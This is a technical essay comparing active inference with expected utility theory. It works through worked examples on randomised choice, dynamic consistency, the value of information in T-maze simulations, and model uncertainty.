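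Raising the passenger's chance of a window from 10 to 11 per cent lowers the risk term by 0.035 nats. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent lowers the term by 0.014, and raising it from 90 to 91 per cent increases the term by 0.009. An expected utility maximiser values each of these steps at the same 0.014. So a percentage point loses its fixed value in active inference, as the trade-off claim says, but the passenger has no doubts about her model, because the machine's odds are printed on the screen.

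Her choice resembles what psychologists call probability matching. If a light comes on at the left 80 per cent of the time and at the right otherwise, many people asked to predict the side choose left about 80 per cent of the time. They are then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, whereas they would be right 80 per cent of the time if they always chose left. The passenger, however, is matching her own preferences rather than a frequency in the world, and this loses her nothing by her own score.

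As the limit result implies, sharper preferences shrink the disagreement with expected utility. If all her utilities are five times as large, the odds in her preference distribution rise from 4:1 to 1,024:1. Getting the window for certain now has a risk term of 0.001 and the 80:20 draw has one of 0.887, so she takes the window, as an expected utility maximiser would. She would still slightly prefer a draw with about a one in a thousand chance of the aisle to getting the window for certain.

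This curvature does not explain the common Allais choices, which also violate independence, because it has the opposite effect. The entropy term adds nothing to the certain 500,000 dollars (Gamble 1) and 0.380 nats to the gamble that might pay more or nothing (Gamble 2), so the agent picks Gamble 1 only if its expected utility is higher by more than 0.380. The difference in expected utility between Gambles 3 and 4 is the same as between Gambles 1 and 2, and the entropy term adds 0.021 more to Gamble 3 than to Gamble 4. An agent that picks Gamble 1 must therefore pick Gamble 3. When the entropy term does produce a violation, the agent picks Gambles 2 and 3, the reverse of the common pattern.

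### Curved objectives and the moments of utility

Ortega and colleagues contrast expected utility with their own objective, which is expected utility minus an information penalty. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions, so randomising can never improve on the best deterministic choice. Their objective is nonlinear in those probabilities, and its best solution usually spreads the choice over several actions.

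They add that a bounded agent responds not just to the average of utility but to all its moments, which include its variance and its skew. Take an even chance of a utility of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. The value that Ortega and colleagues assign to a lottery Q, its certainty equivalent, is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}$$

The gamble's value is 0.620 when α = 1, because variance then adds to the value, and 0.380 when α = −1, because variance then subtracts from it.

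This departure from expected utility is different from the passenger's. The sum inside the logarithm is linear in Q, and taking a logarithm does not change the order. For a positive α, ranking lotteries by this formula is the same as ranking them by the expected value of e<sup>αU</sup>, which is expected utility with a more steeply curved utility function. (For a negative α, the utility function is −e<sup>αU</sup>.) An agent can therefore respond to every moment of its original utility and still satisfy independence. This may be why the framework has trouble explaining the Allais choices. Ortega and Braun say in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) that explaining them is less straightforward than explaining Ellsberg's urns, and suggest that α might have to change with the context.

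The passenger's entropy bonus, by contrast, does not depend on how utility is spread. If she likes seats 12A and 14A equally, a coin toss between them has no variance in utility, yet it scores 0.693 nats higher than getting either seat for certain. So "sensitive to all moments" is a fair description of the bounded agent's attitude to lotteries, but not of hers.

### Paying for a coin toss

Someone who values randomness for its own sake seems open to exploitation. Suppose a fee simply adds its cost, in nats, to the passenger's score. She would pay up to 0.223 to have the machine draw her seat rather than take the window for certain, because she prefers the draw. Once she sees the result, she would pay up to 0.223 to draw again if she got the window, and up to 1.609 if she got the aisle. On average, she would pay up to 0.500 nats to draw again, which is exactly the entropy of the draw. She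 valued that entropy beforehand, and it disappears each time she sees a result. If the machine lets her draw again whatever the result, she can go on paying while her chance of a window stays at 80 per cent.

She also breaks her own plans. Before the draw, the plan "draw, and draw again only if I get the aisle" gives her a 96 per cent chance of a window and a risk term of 0.111. The plan "draw, and keep what I get" has a risk term of zero, so she adopts it, but when she gets the aisle she wants to draw again.

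The economist Peter Hammond built an argument for expected utility on conflicts of this sort. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, set out its structure:

1. Suppose an agent facing a simple choice between p and q picks p.
2. Now embed the choice in a larger problem. With probability a the agent gets to choose between p and q, and otherwise it gets r.
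3. Consequentialism, in Hammond's sense, requires the agent to choose in the same way whenever it faces the same remaining options, whatever came before. So it picks p here as well.
4. Dynamic consistency requires that what it picks when the time comes is what it would have planned at the start. So at the start it prefers p with probability a and r otherwise to q with probability a and r otherwise.

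Step 4 is the independence axiom. With continuity added, the agent has to maximise expected utility.

The passenger fails the test in a single step. Suppose the machine gives her a window with probability 0.8 and otherwise asks her to choose a seat. Before she knows whether it will ask, her best plan is to choose the aisle if asked, since that makes her overall chances of window and aisle 80:20. When the machine does ask, the aisle has a risk term of 1.609 and the window 0.223, so she takes the window. If she can foresee this, she would accept a penalty of up to 0.223 nats to have the machine assign her the aisle instead of letting her choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can interpret such losses as an aversion to new information or to having more choice later. Either aversion is odd in a theory known for rewarding curiosity.

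### Whether past risks still count

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) rejects the consequentialism in step 3. Machina argues that an agent whose preferences are not separable across possibilities has no reason to ignore the possibilities that did not happen. Gul and Lantto quote him as saying that a risk that the agent bore but that did not come about is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, and when the loser asks for another toss, she refuses because he has already had his chance. Her behaviour is consistent, and nobody can exploit it to extract money from her.

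Gul and Lantto accept part of this and propose a weaker requirement. If a lottery that was optimal at the start is still on offer later, and nothing else on offer is new, choosing it should still be optimal, because the agent has neither lost nor gained anything and so cannot be disappointed or elated. For agents with continuous preferences who always prefer a higher chance of a better prize, they prove that this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, which means that an agent that ranks two lotteries equal must rank any mixture of them equal to both.

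The passenger violates betweenness badly. The certain window and the fair coin toss both have a risk term of 0.223, but an even mixture of the two, which gives her a window three times in four, has a risk term of only 0.007. Machina's mother also violates betweenness, but Gul and Lantto attribute her violation to fairness, which they think may matter less to a theory of rational behaviour under uncertainty.

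Fairness can be a good reason to value a coin toss, as Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. In their example, an official must give an indivisible good to Robbie or Bobbie and prefers to toss a coin for it. They explain this preference by proposing that half a chance of the good is worth more than half the value of the good. If each equal increase in a person's chance is worth less than the one before, dividing the chances evenly is worth most. After the toss, giving the good to Bobbie is not the same act as giving it to him without a toss, because Robbie had an equal chance. On this view, the official can violate the axioms for a single choice without choosing inconsistently over time.

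The entropy term has the same shape. It is the sum of −p ln p over the outcomes, so each extra point of probability for an outcome adds less than the one before. But the reason for that shape in Robbie and Bobbie's case is that each of them has a claim, and this reason doesn't carry over to the aisle seat, which has no claim.

Scott Garrabrant defends a similar violation in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. A married couple must move to Atlanta, which she prefers, or to Boston, which he prefers more strongly. If these were the only possibilities, they would choose Boston. But there is an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would love and she would like about as much as Boston. They plan to move to Atlanta if the offer falls through, because he would do so well if it came through.

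Garrabrant's rule computes an expected utility for each set of preferences and takes their geometric average. With equal weights, ranking options by geometric average is the same as ranking them by product. Suppose, for illustration, that he gives Atlanta, Boston and California utilities of 1, 4 and 10, and she gives them 3, 1 and 1. Boston beats Atlanta, with a product of 4 against 3. But the ranking reverses when each city is instead the fallback to an 80% chance of California. "California, or else Atlanta" gives him 8.2 and her 1.4, a product of 11.5, while "California, or else Boston" gives him 8.8 and her 1, a product of 8.8.

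The standard objection is that, once the offer has fallen through, the couple will pay a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they will not want to, because they still give weight to the worlds in which the man got California and follow the policy they chose when those worlds were possible. Garrabrant calls this being updateless, and thinks a single person can reasonably treat her own conflicting preferences this way. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the same theme, goes further and suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be the ones that violate independence.

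Philosophers call this way out resolute choice, and it has a well-known difficulty. If the couple would now prefer Boston, all things considered, it is hard to see why going to Atlanta would be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who cares about honouring a plan should include that concern in the description of the outcomes, which makes it an ordinary preference. Gustafsson (2022) argues against resolute choice in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*. Garrabrant has to answer that the couple's all-things-considered preference also takes into account the worlds that did not happen.

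Even if the couple's defence works, it isn't available to the usual active inference agent. In the 2013 scheme of Friston and colleagues, the value of a plan depends on the final states it can reach from the current state. Each time the state changes, the agent recalculates the entropy and ignores the risks it has already run. The agent is therefore consequentialist in Hammond's sense and has an objective that is nonlinear in probability, which is the combination Hammond argues against.

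A modeller could fix this by giving the agent preferences over whole sequences of events. The divergence for a sequence is the divergence for its first step plus the average divergence for what follows. Once the first step is over, nothing the agent does next can change its contribution, so the plan that was best at the start stays best. Ortega and Braun use this structure to break a long decision into nested problems, which the agent can solve backwards from the last step.

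Suppose the passenger's preferences assign probability 0.8 to drawing the window and 0.2 to drawing the aisle, and then 0.99 to keeping whichever seat she gets. Keeping her seat diverges from these preferences by 0.010 nats. Drawing again diverges by 0.429 nats if she has the window and 3.186 if she has the aisle, so she draws once and sits down, as she planned. She still likes the draw, but nobody can make her pay for a second one. However, the modeller now has to specify how much she cares about keeping her seat as well as which seat she gets.

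### What the entropy term could be for

Consistency does not explain why anyone should want an 80:20 draw. Entropy fits most naturally in a rule about belief. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain the maximum entropy principle with many throws of a die that average two dots. Countless sets of frequencies would give that average. The principle selects the one with the highest entropy, because more sequences of throws produce it than any other. A forecaster who follows the principle does not claim to know more than she does. But a passenger who chooses a plan because its results will be spread out is creating uncertainty, not just acknowledging what is already there.

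Friston and colleagues interpret the entropy term as keeping options open. An agent that likes all final states equally maximises their entropy, and a new state gets a bonus if it gives access to states that were out of reach. But entropy measures how unpredictable a plan's result is, not how much choice the agent has. Suppose a hall has ten open doors to ten rooms, and a trapdoor next to it drops people into one of the same rooms with equal probability. An agent that wants to keep its options open would choose the hall. Yet each plan that goes through the hall specifies one room, so its final entropy is zero, while taking the trapdoor gives an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.303 nats.

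Designers of learning systems often add an entropy term to an agent's objective. Gottwald and Braun give two of their reasons, which are to encourage exploration and to penalise overly deterministic behaviour that biases the agent's estimates of reward. Ortega and colleagues point out that an opponent who can rearrange the options can exploit an agent that always inspects them in the same order. These are good reasons for an agent to randomise its own actions when it has something to learn or an opponent to outwit. They don't apply to the passenger, who has nothing to learn and no opponent, and whose bonus is the same when the machine supplies the randomness.

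Hedging makes better sense for a population. A plant might have one kind of seed that survives only wet years and another that survives only dry ones, in a place where four years in five are wet. A line that produces only the first kind dies out in the first dry year. Over many years, the line that grows fastest produces the two kinds in the ratio 80 to 20. A mixture is better than either pure strategy because all the seeds of one year share the same weather and growth multiplies from year to year. However, this is still expected utility maximisation, with the logarithm of the number of surviving seeds as the utility. This utility also penalises certainty far more than the risk term does. Producing only wet-year seeds eventually leads to extinction, whereas choosing the window for certain gives the passenger a risk of only 0.223 nats.

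The most convincing reading is that the term represents the work needed to control an outcome. Ortega and Braun start from physics, where pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −ln p. They argue that the same relation holds for forcing any system into a state it would otherwise reach with probability p. Suppose the airline gives the passenger a window seat half the time if she does nothing, and the window is worth 1.386 nats more to her than the aisle.

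| Chance of a window | Gain in expected utility over the aisle | Cost of control | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (do nothing) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 1.109 | 0.193 | 0.916 |
| 100% | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The net values differ by the same amounts as the risk terms in the earlier table, so the ranking is the same. But the passenger no longer likes randomness. She stops nagging the airline when the last 20 points of probability would take more effort than they are worth. She would never pay for a coin toss, because she gets randomness for free. An economist could accept all of this by counting the effort among the outcomes.

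Two features of active inference fit this reading badly. First, Ortega and Braun let the exchange rate between information and effort differ between systems, since turning a train round takes more energy than moving a molecule, whereas G fixes the rate at one nat of entropy for one nat of log preference. Second, a cost of control depends on what would have happened without any control. If the airline was going to give the passenger a window seat anyway, making it certain takes no effort, and she should accept it. The risk term is still 0.223 nats, because her preference distribution does not depend on what the airline would have done.

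## What information is worth in each theory

Before taking the rain bet, the bettor might phone someone in the city. Some proponents of active inference hold that an expected utility maximiser would see no reason to call. Their main evidence comes from a small maze.

### The T-maze

A mouse starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One upper arm holds cheese, worth 1, and the other holds a punishment, worth −1. The two arms are equally likely to hold the cheese, and a cue in the lower arm shows which one does. The mouse has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm once it has entered, so it should visit the cue first.

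Sajid and colleagues simulated 50 trials of this maze, with log preferences of 6 for the cheese and −6 for the wrong arm. The agent that minimised G went to the cue first in every trial. The agent that maximised expected utility was as likely to stay in the centre as to visit the cue, which they attribute to it placing no value on the information it would gain.

Kuhn replies that an expected utility maximiser would compare two lotteries. Guessing an arm is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Visiting the cue and then going to the arm it indicates is worth 1 for certain, so the agent visits the cue.

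The two sides disagree because they let the agent choose from different plans. Sajid and colleagues gave each agent ten sequences of moves fixed in advance. Their list included the first four plans below but not the last.

| Plan | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, then go left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go left and stay there | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Visit the cue, then go left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
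| Visit the cue, then go right | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visit the cue, then go where it indicates | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All ten listed plans have an expected utility of zero, so an agent that ranked them by expected utility would be indifferent between them. But expected utility theory also allows the last plan. In Savage's theory an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, and this plan assigns the cheese to both states. Friston and colleagues' *Sophisticated Inference* says that a game like this confounds agents who follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but that is true only of sequences fixed in advance.

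In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues use a maze in which each move spent in an upper arm wins or loses 1,000 dollars, and the agent can leave an arm after entering it. Visiting the cue first brings 1,000 dollars for certain. Trying an arm first brings 2,000 dollars if it is the right arm and nothing if it is the wrong one, because the agent can then switch arms and win back its loss. They conclude that maximising expected reward makes an agent neither sensitive to information nor risk averse. Their reward maximiser assigns every first move an expected reward of zero, so it picks one at random and stays in the centre a quarter of the time.

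An agent that added up the rewards of both moves would never stay in the centre, because it would then have to guess on its last move. It would be indifferent between going to the cue first and going straight to an arm, since both pay 1,000 dollars on average. Kuhn points out that an agent with a concave utility function would prefer the cue. If utility is the square root of total winnings in thousands of dollars, going to the cue first has an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.71 for going straight to an arm.

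Da Costa and colleagues say that their active inference agent avoids the upper arms because it might be punished there. But with log preferences of 1,000 and −1,000, the risk term is the same for an arm as for the cue, because the log preferences average zero in both places and the agent is equally uncertain about where the reward lies. So in active inference too, caution has to come from the preferences. They accept that small changes to the rewards, such as a loss of 1,001 dollars instead of 1,000, would make a reward maximiser visit the cue, but they object that nothing determines the right change and that such tuning is impractical in complex environments. That is a fair objection to ad hoc penalties, but a concave utility function describes how much the agent values money, and economists can estimate it from other choices.

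### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Suppose an agent can choose an act now, or make a free observation o first and then choose. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of act a now, and EU(a|o) its expected utility after the observation. Averaging EU(a|o) over the possible observations gives EU(a) again. If a* is the best act now, the agent can still choose it after any observation, so

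$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a EU(a\mid o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P(o)\,EU(a^*\mid o) \;=\; EU(a^*)$$

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The difference is the value of the information. It is zero if a* would still be a best act whatever the agent observed, and positive otherwise. In the T-maze it is 1 for a perfect cue, and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time.

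Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Savage with the result as well, and extends it to agents who update on uncertain evidence. The proof has presuppositions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the conclusion is false without them. One is that observing does not change what the acts achieve. This fails for a reader choosing between detective novels, who would be worse off if she learned the endings first. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the usual defence that learning has a hidden drawback in such cases, here the lost suspense. Seeing the cue in the maze has no such drawback, because it does not move the cheese.

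*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) applies the same idea to a series of decisions with hidden states. It compares the best planner that adapts to what it observes with one that plans as if it will observe nothing. The adaptive planner's expected reward is always at least as high, and the difference is the value of information. The expected utility agents in the maze simulations plan as if they will observe nothing.

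Wei also describes a shortcut that leads an agent to ignore the cue for the opposite reason. The agent assumes it will see the true state at the next step whatever it does, so it has no reason to look for information now. Both agents wrongly predict what they will know, and both would choose better with the same utilities if they predicted it correctly.

### Information that changes no decision

Active inference and expected utility theory differ when information is useless. Suppose a dinner guest can have cake or fruit, and her log preference for cake is 0.5 higher than for fruit. Her host has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a cup, which he will lift if she takes the fruit. She does not care how the coin landed, and none of her later choices depend on it.

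An expected utility maximiser chooses the cake. By Good's theorem, seeing the coin is worth zero to her because it cannot change what she does. In the information-gain form of G, seeing the coin moves the guest's belief from one half to certainty, a gain of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The fruit then scores 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 higher than the cake, so this guest chooses the fruit. Seeing ten covered coins would be worth 6.93 nats to her, enough to outweigh a thousand-to-one preference for cake.

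An expected utility maximiser might also want to see the coin, if she enjoys finding things out. An economist would count that enjoyment as part of the outcome, and how much it counts would depend on her tastes. In active inference, the corresponding value depends only on her beliefs. If the cheese and the punishment in the T-maze were worth 10 and −10, the cue would be worth 10 to an expected utility maximiser, and if nothing were at stake, it would be worth nothing to her. The cue's information gain is 0.693 nats whatever the stakes.

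Friston and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They say expected free energy requires an agent to seek information "beyond what is necessary for solving a particular task", which lets the theory account for curiosity. They simulated a rat in an unfamiliar maze of 64 squares, some of which gave mild shocks. The rat preferred to avoid shocks but otherwise had no preference about where it was. With the novelty term, which rewards learning about the model's parameters, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves. With expected utility alone, it found that its starting square was safe and stayed there.

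If avoiding shocks is all the rat will ever want, staying put is the better choice. Exploring makes sense if the rat may later have to cross the maze, but a planner that looked far enough ahead would explore for that reason, without a bonus.

### A substitute for looking ahead

Wei argues that adding an information gain bonus to the score makes up for part of the reward that an agent loses by planning in fixed sequences. Such an agent cannot foresee what the cue will let it do, but the bonus gives it another reason to visit the cue. Once there, it replans with its new beliefs and goes to the cheese.

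Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward such an agent can lose compared with the best adaptive planner. The limit is lower with the bonus than without it, but that does not guarantee a smaller loss. Wei also assumes that each action provides at least 2 nats of information, whereas the cue in the T-maze can provide at most 0.693 nats.

Information gain is a rough measure of usefulness even in the T-maze, as the table shows for prizes of 1 and −1.

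| How often the cue is right | Value to an expected utility maximiser | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.131 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.495 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.693 |

A weak cue is worth ten times as much as its information gain would suggest. An agent that scores fixed sequences of moves can also count the same information twice, because it predicts its later beliefs as if it had seen nothing along the way. Using both moves on a perfect cue therefore scores 1.386 nats, even though the agent learns nothing from the second move.

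The bonus matters less when the agent's preferences are stronger. If the guest's preferences were twice as strong, her log preference for cake would be 1.0 higher and she would take the cake. Wei warns that an agent with weak preferences may be "distracted" from its task by information. The bonus is a reasonable rule of thumb for agents that cannot plan far ahead, but the guest does not need one because she already knows that nothing depends on the coin.

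### How the modeller writes the preferences

The guest's choice also depends on the model treating "fruit and heads" and "fruit and tails" as separate observations. Each has a log preference 0.5 below that of cake. As probabilities, these preferences are 0.274 for each fruit observation and 0.452 for cake, so fruit has the larger total.

A modeller could instead first assign preferences to the desserts alone, giving cake 0.622 and fruit 0.378, and then split the 0.378 equally between heads and tails. This lowers the log preference for each fruit observation by 0.693, which exactly cancels the information gain, so the guest chooses the cake. The version of G with preferences over states makes this split automatically.

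In their maze, Sajid and colleagues gave each of the two cue colours the same log preference as the single observation available in the centre, rather than splitting that preference between the colours. With a split preference and a perfect cue, an active inference agent that looked one move ahead would be indifferent between the cue and the centre, which is the fault they found in the expected utility agent. If the cue were right 95 per cent of the time, the active inference agent would prefer the centre by 0.199 nats, because the cue is slightly ambiguous and the centre, which always looks the same, is not. The agent's interest in the cue therefore comes partly from how the modeller assigned the preferences, not from G alone.

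### Planning with future beliefs

The recursive agent of *Sophisticated Inference* takes its future beliefs into account, so it can consider the plan missing from the list of ten. Friston and colleagues tested this in a T-maze with log preferences of 2 and −2 and a cue that was right 95 per cent of the time. When they made the cue unpleasant, with a penalty of 1, the sophisticated rat still visited it. A rat that minimised G but looked only one move ahead stayed in the centre and learned nothing, because the information gain of 0.495 nats was less than the penalty.

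The experiments also included a rat guided by expected utility alone, but it looked only one move ahead. Looking two moves ahead, it would have valued the cue at 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8, or 0.8 after subtracting the penalty of 1 in the second experiment, and would have visited it in both experiments. In this maze, foresight is enough to make the cue attractive, even without an information bonus.

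Sophisticated planning also weakens the case for the bonus. The planner already values the cue because it leads to the cheese, so the bonus is added on top of that value instead of making up for a lack of foresight. Wei therefore says that we can no longer view the sophisticated version as an approximation to the best reward-maximising plan. The bonus is harmless in the T-maze, where the cue is worth visiting anyway, but it still leads the guest to choose the fruit.

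When preferences are strong enough, the bonus no longer matters, leaving the difference in planning that Da Costa and colleagues found between the standard and recursive agents. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) adds that recursive scoring keeps the value of later choices consistent over time, as Bellman's method requires.

#### Separating the bonus from the planning

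In 2026, Nuijten and de Vries tested the information bonus and adaptive planning separately. They ran 100 episodes per agent in their maze with a cue, a random return position and a safe exit. In the table, "adaptive" means that planned later moves can depend on what happens first.

| Agent | Information bonus | Adaptive | Visited the cue | Reached the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational agent | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
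| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| Variational agent with independent moves | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Standard active inference | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
| Reward-seeking variational agent | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |

The variational agents use no tree search, so Nuijten and de Vries conclude that the advantage of sophisticated inference comes from combining the bonus with adaptive plans, not from the search. The third row supports their claim that adaptive plans are needed, since that agent always visited the cue but almost never used it well.

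The last row is weaker evidence that an agent needs the bonus, because in the model that Nuijten and de Vries use, every later move can depend on the reward's true location, whether or not the agent has visited the cue. The agent therefore plans as if it will learn the location anyway, much as in the shortcut Wei describes. This explains the apparent conflict with Good's theorem, in which an adaptive, reward-seeking agent ignored a cue that would have shown it where to go.

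The T-maze experiment by Nuijten and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its two agents without the bonus could plan moves that depended on where they were, but not on what the cue had shown them. They never visited the cue in 200 episodes and found the reward about half the time. Neither experiment included a reward-seeking agent whose later moves depended on exactly what it would have observed by then. In the maze with the safe exit, such an agent would compare a reward of 1 for using the cue with 0.33 for leaving safely, so it would visit the cue.

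Nuijten and colleagues also tested agents in a grid world where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around them. The agent with the bonus and the reward-seeking agent both succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes. The task had no separate cue to visit, and the agents came across the key and the door as they moved around.

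## Model uncertainty, and what classical theory does with it

The mouse in the T-maze does not know which arm holds the cheese, but it knows that exactly one of them does and how often the cue is right. One objection to expected utility theory is that it suits only agents like this, which understand how their world works but lack a few facts about it. If the objection is correct, the theory does not apply to an agent that is unsure of its own model, and nothing guarantees that such an agent trades off probability and utility at a fixed rate.

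### Four levels of uncertainty

The bettor who met a traveller with an umbrella could be uncertain about the distant city in four ways.

| What she is unsure of | In the umbrella example | What deals with it, according to Friston |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state | Is the city having a wet spell? | Inference |
| The parameters | How often do people there carry umbrellas in a wet spell? | Learning |
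| Which of her models holds | Do people there carry umbrellas against the rain or against the sun? | Model selection |
| Whether any of them holds | Is there some other reason, such as an airline that gives every passenger an umbrella? | – |

In *Really radical?*, a commentary on a theory of how people decide, Friston (2023) matches the first three levels to these processes. In his view, all three processes maximise the evidence for a model, which is the probability of the agent's observations under that model. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, inference is fast, learning is slow, and the agent selects a model only after it has gathered enough data.

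To a Bayesian, the first three levels are much alike, because at each one the bettor has a list of possibilities and a probability for every item on it. She could even treat "rain or sun" as another hidden state that never changes. At the fourth level she has no such list. She suspects that she has overlooked something, but she cannot work out from that suspicion how likely the next traveller is to carry an umbrella.

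Some economists make the same distinction. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) separates uncertainty about which model is right from misspecification, which arises because every model simplifies and is therefore wrong in ways its user does not fully know. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* treats the first as uncertainty about the prior over models, and misspecification as uncertainty about the likelihoods, the probabilities that each model gives to the data.

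### Averaging over models

Suppose a bettor wins a prize worth 1 unit of utility if she draws a black ball from an urn of 100 balls. She has two models of the urn, one with 20 black balls and one with 80. She finds them equally plausible, so she gives each a weight of one half.

The standard Bayesian treatment is to average. The chance of black is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5, the same as a bet on an urn that she knows to be half black. It makes no difference whether she works out the expected utility under each model and averages the results, or averages the probabilities first:

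$$\sum_m w_m \sum_x P(x\mid m)\,u(x) \;=\; \sum_x \Big[\sum_m w_m\,P(x\mid m)\Big]\,u(x)$$

Here w<sub>m</sub> is the weight on model m. The bet's value is therefore linear in the weights as well as in the probabilities. If w is the weight on the 80-ball model, the value is 0.2 + 0.6w, and each extra percentage point of weight adds 0.006, whatever the starting weight.

Model uncertainty does affect what she does next. Suppose she draws a black ball and puts it back. Black was four times as likely under the 80-ball model as under the other, so the weights move to 0.8 and 0.2, and her probability of drawing black again rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With the urn she knows is half black, it would have stayed at 0.5. If she can choose which colour to bet on for the second draw, she should choose the one she has just drawn. This strategy wins 68 per cent of the time under either model.

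It can also make her more cautious. Suppose she receives 10 dollars for each black ball in two draws, and her utility is the square root of her total winnings.

| Black balls in two draws | Two-model urn | Urn known to be half black |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 25% |
| One | 32% | 50% |
| Two | 34% | 25% |
| Certainty equivalent | $6.41 | $7.29 |

Both urns pay 10 dollars on average, but her winnings vary more with the two-model urn, because an urn that is bad for the first draw is also bad for the second. She would therefore accept 88 cents less for it than for the other urn. She is maximising expected utility exactly, with an ordinary curved utility function, though an economist watching her might think she distrusted her models. The difference between the urns disappears if she draws only once.

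Ortega and colleagues nevertheless list model uncertainty as one of two open problems for expected utility theory. Their example is a choice between a box whose contents the agent can see and a box of 100 black and white balls whose contents she cannot. The theory can handle hidden contents. The agent can give equal weight to each of the 101 possible numbers of black balls, which makes the chance of drawing black 50 per cent, rising to 67 per cent after one black draw. But Ortega and colleagues also suggest that someone might hold this model and still value the box less because she distrusts the model. The theory has no place for this discount once she has averaged over the possible contents.

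An active inference agent also averages over its uncertainty. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, the agent's starting beliefs about the parameters are an average over the candidate models. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), the agent predicts the next state by drawing parameters from its current beliefs and then drawing a state from those parameters, so its predictions are averaged over the possible parameter values.

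For a single draw, the risk term therefore has the same value for the two-model urn as for a fair coin. But unlike a coin toss, a draw from the urn gives her information about which model is right.

| Weight on the 80-ball model | Expected utility of the bet | Information gain about the model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.193 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.147 |
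| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

Expected utility rises by the same 0.15 at every step. Information gain rises and then falls, so the score of an agent that counts it is nonlinear in the weights. But this nonlinearity favours uncertainty, as the novelty term does. At equal weights, it makes the urn more attractive than the coin by 0.193 nats.

### Committing to one model

Averaging over every model indefinitely takes a lot of work, and active inference agents often settle on a single model. The main example in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* is a puzzle with three coloured balls. The agent can look at only one ball at a time and has to name a colour. If the centre ball is green, the correct answer is green. If it is red, the correct answer is the left ball's colour, and if it is blue, the right ball's colour.

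The agent knows everything about the game except this rule. There are 432 combinations of circumstances, so if each could independently be right or wrong, there would be 2<sup>432</sup> possible rules. Friston and his co-authors cut these to 81 by assuming that the colour of one ball always determines which ball to copy. The agent starts with the average of the 81, chooses answers that help it tell them apart, and commits to a rule when the odds in its favour reach about nine million to one (16 nats).

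Over 64 games, the agent most often needed about 14 trials to find the rule. Giving it a bonus for information about rules and parameters cut the average from 28.5 trials to 19.4. In one game, it committed to a wrong rule after six trials. With the odds so strongly against a mistake, even one in 64 games suggests that the agent's method of scoring rules makes it overconfident, although the true rule was among those it was considering.

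The puzzle cannot show how model uncertainty affects the trade-off between probability and utility. The modellers gave the agent no preference between right and wrong answers until it had committed to a rule, so before then it had no utility to weigh against probability.

When the agent commits to one model and drops the alternatives, its predictions jump, which breaks the linearity in the weights. If the bettor adopted the 80-ball model as soon as it was three times as likely as the other, the bet's value would jump from 0.65 to 0.8. At the threshold in the puzzle, the jump would be less than a ten-millionth. The jump is a side effect of saving work, and a stricter threshold can make it arbitrarily small.

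### Small worlds

The charge against classical theory is stronger when it targets what the theory takes as given. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. He used the distinction to explain profit. A firm can insure against a risk and treat the premium as a cost, but nobody can calculate a premium for the failure of an entirely new kind of business, so the owner bears that uncertainty and profits if things go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in Knight's terms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only choices under risk.

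Savage seems to remove Knight's distinction, because an agent who satisfies his axioms acts as if it had a probability for every event, including the failure of a new kind of business. But Savage intended his theory for small worlds, in which the agent can list every relevant state and consider in advance what it would do in each. He contrasted "look before you leap" with "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first proverb would require a person to plan the rest of her life in detail, covering everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not plan so completely even for a picnic or a game of chess.

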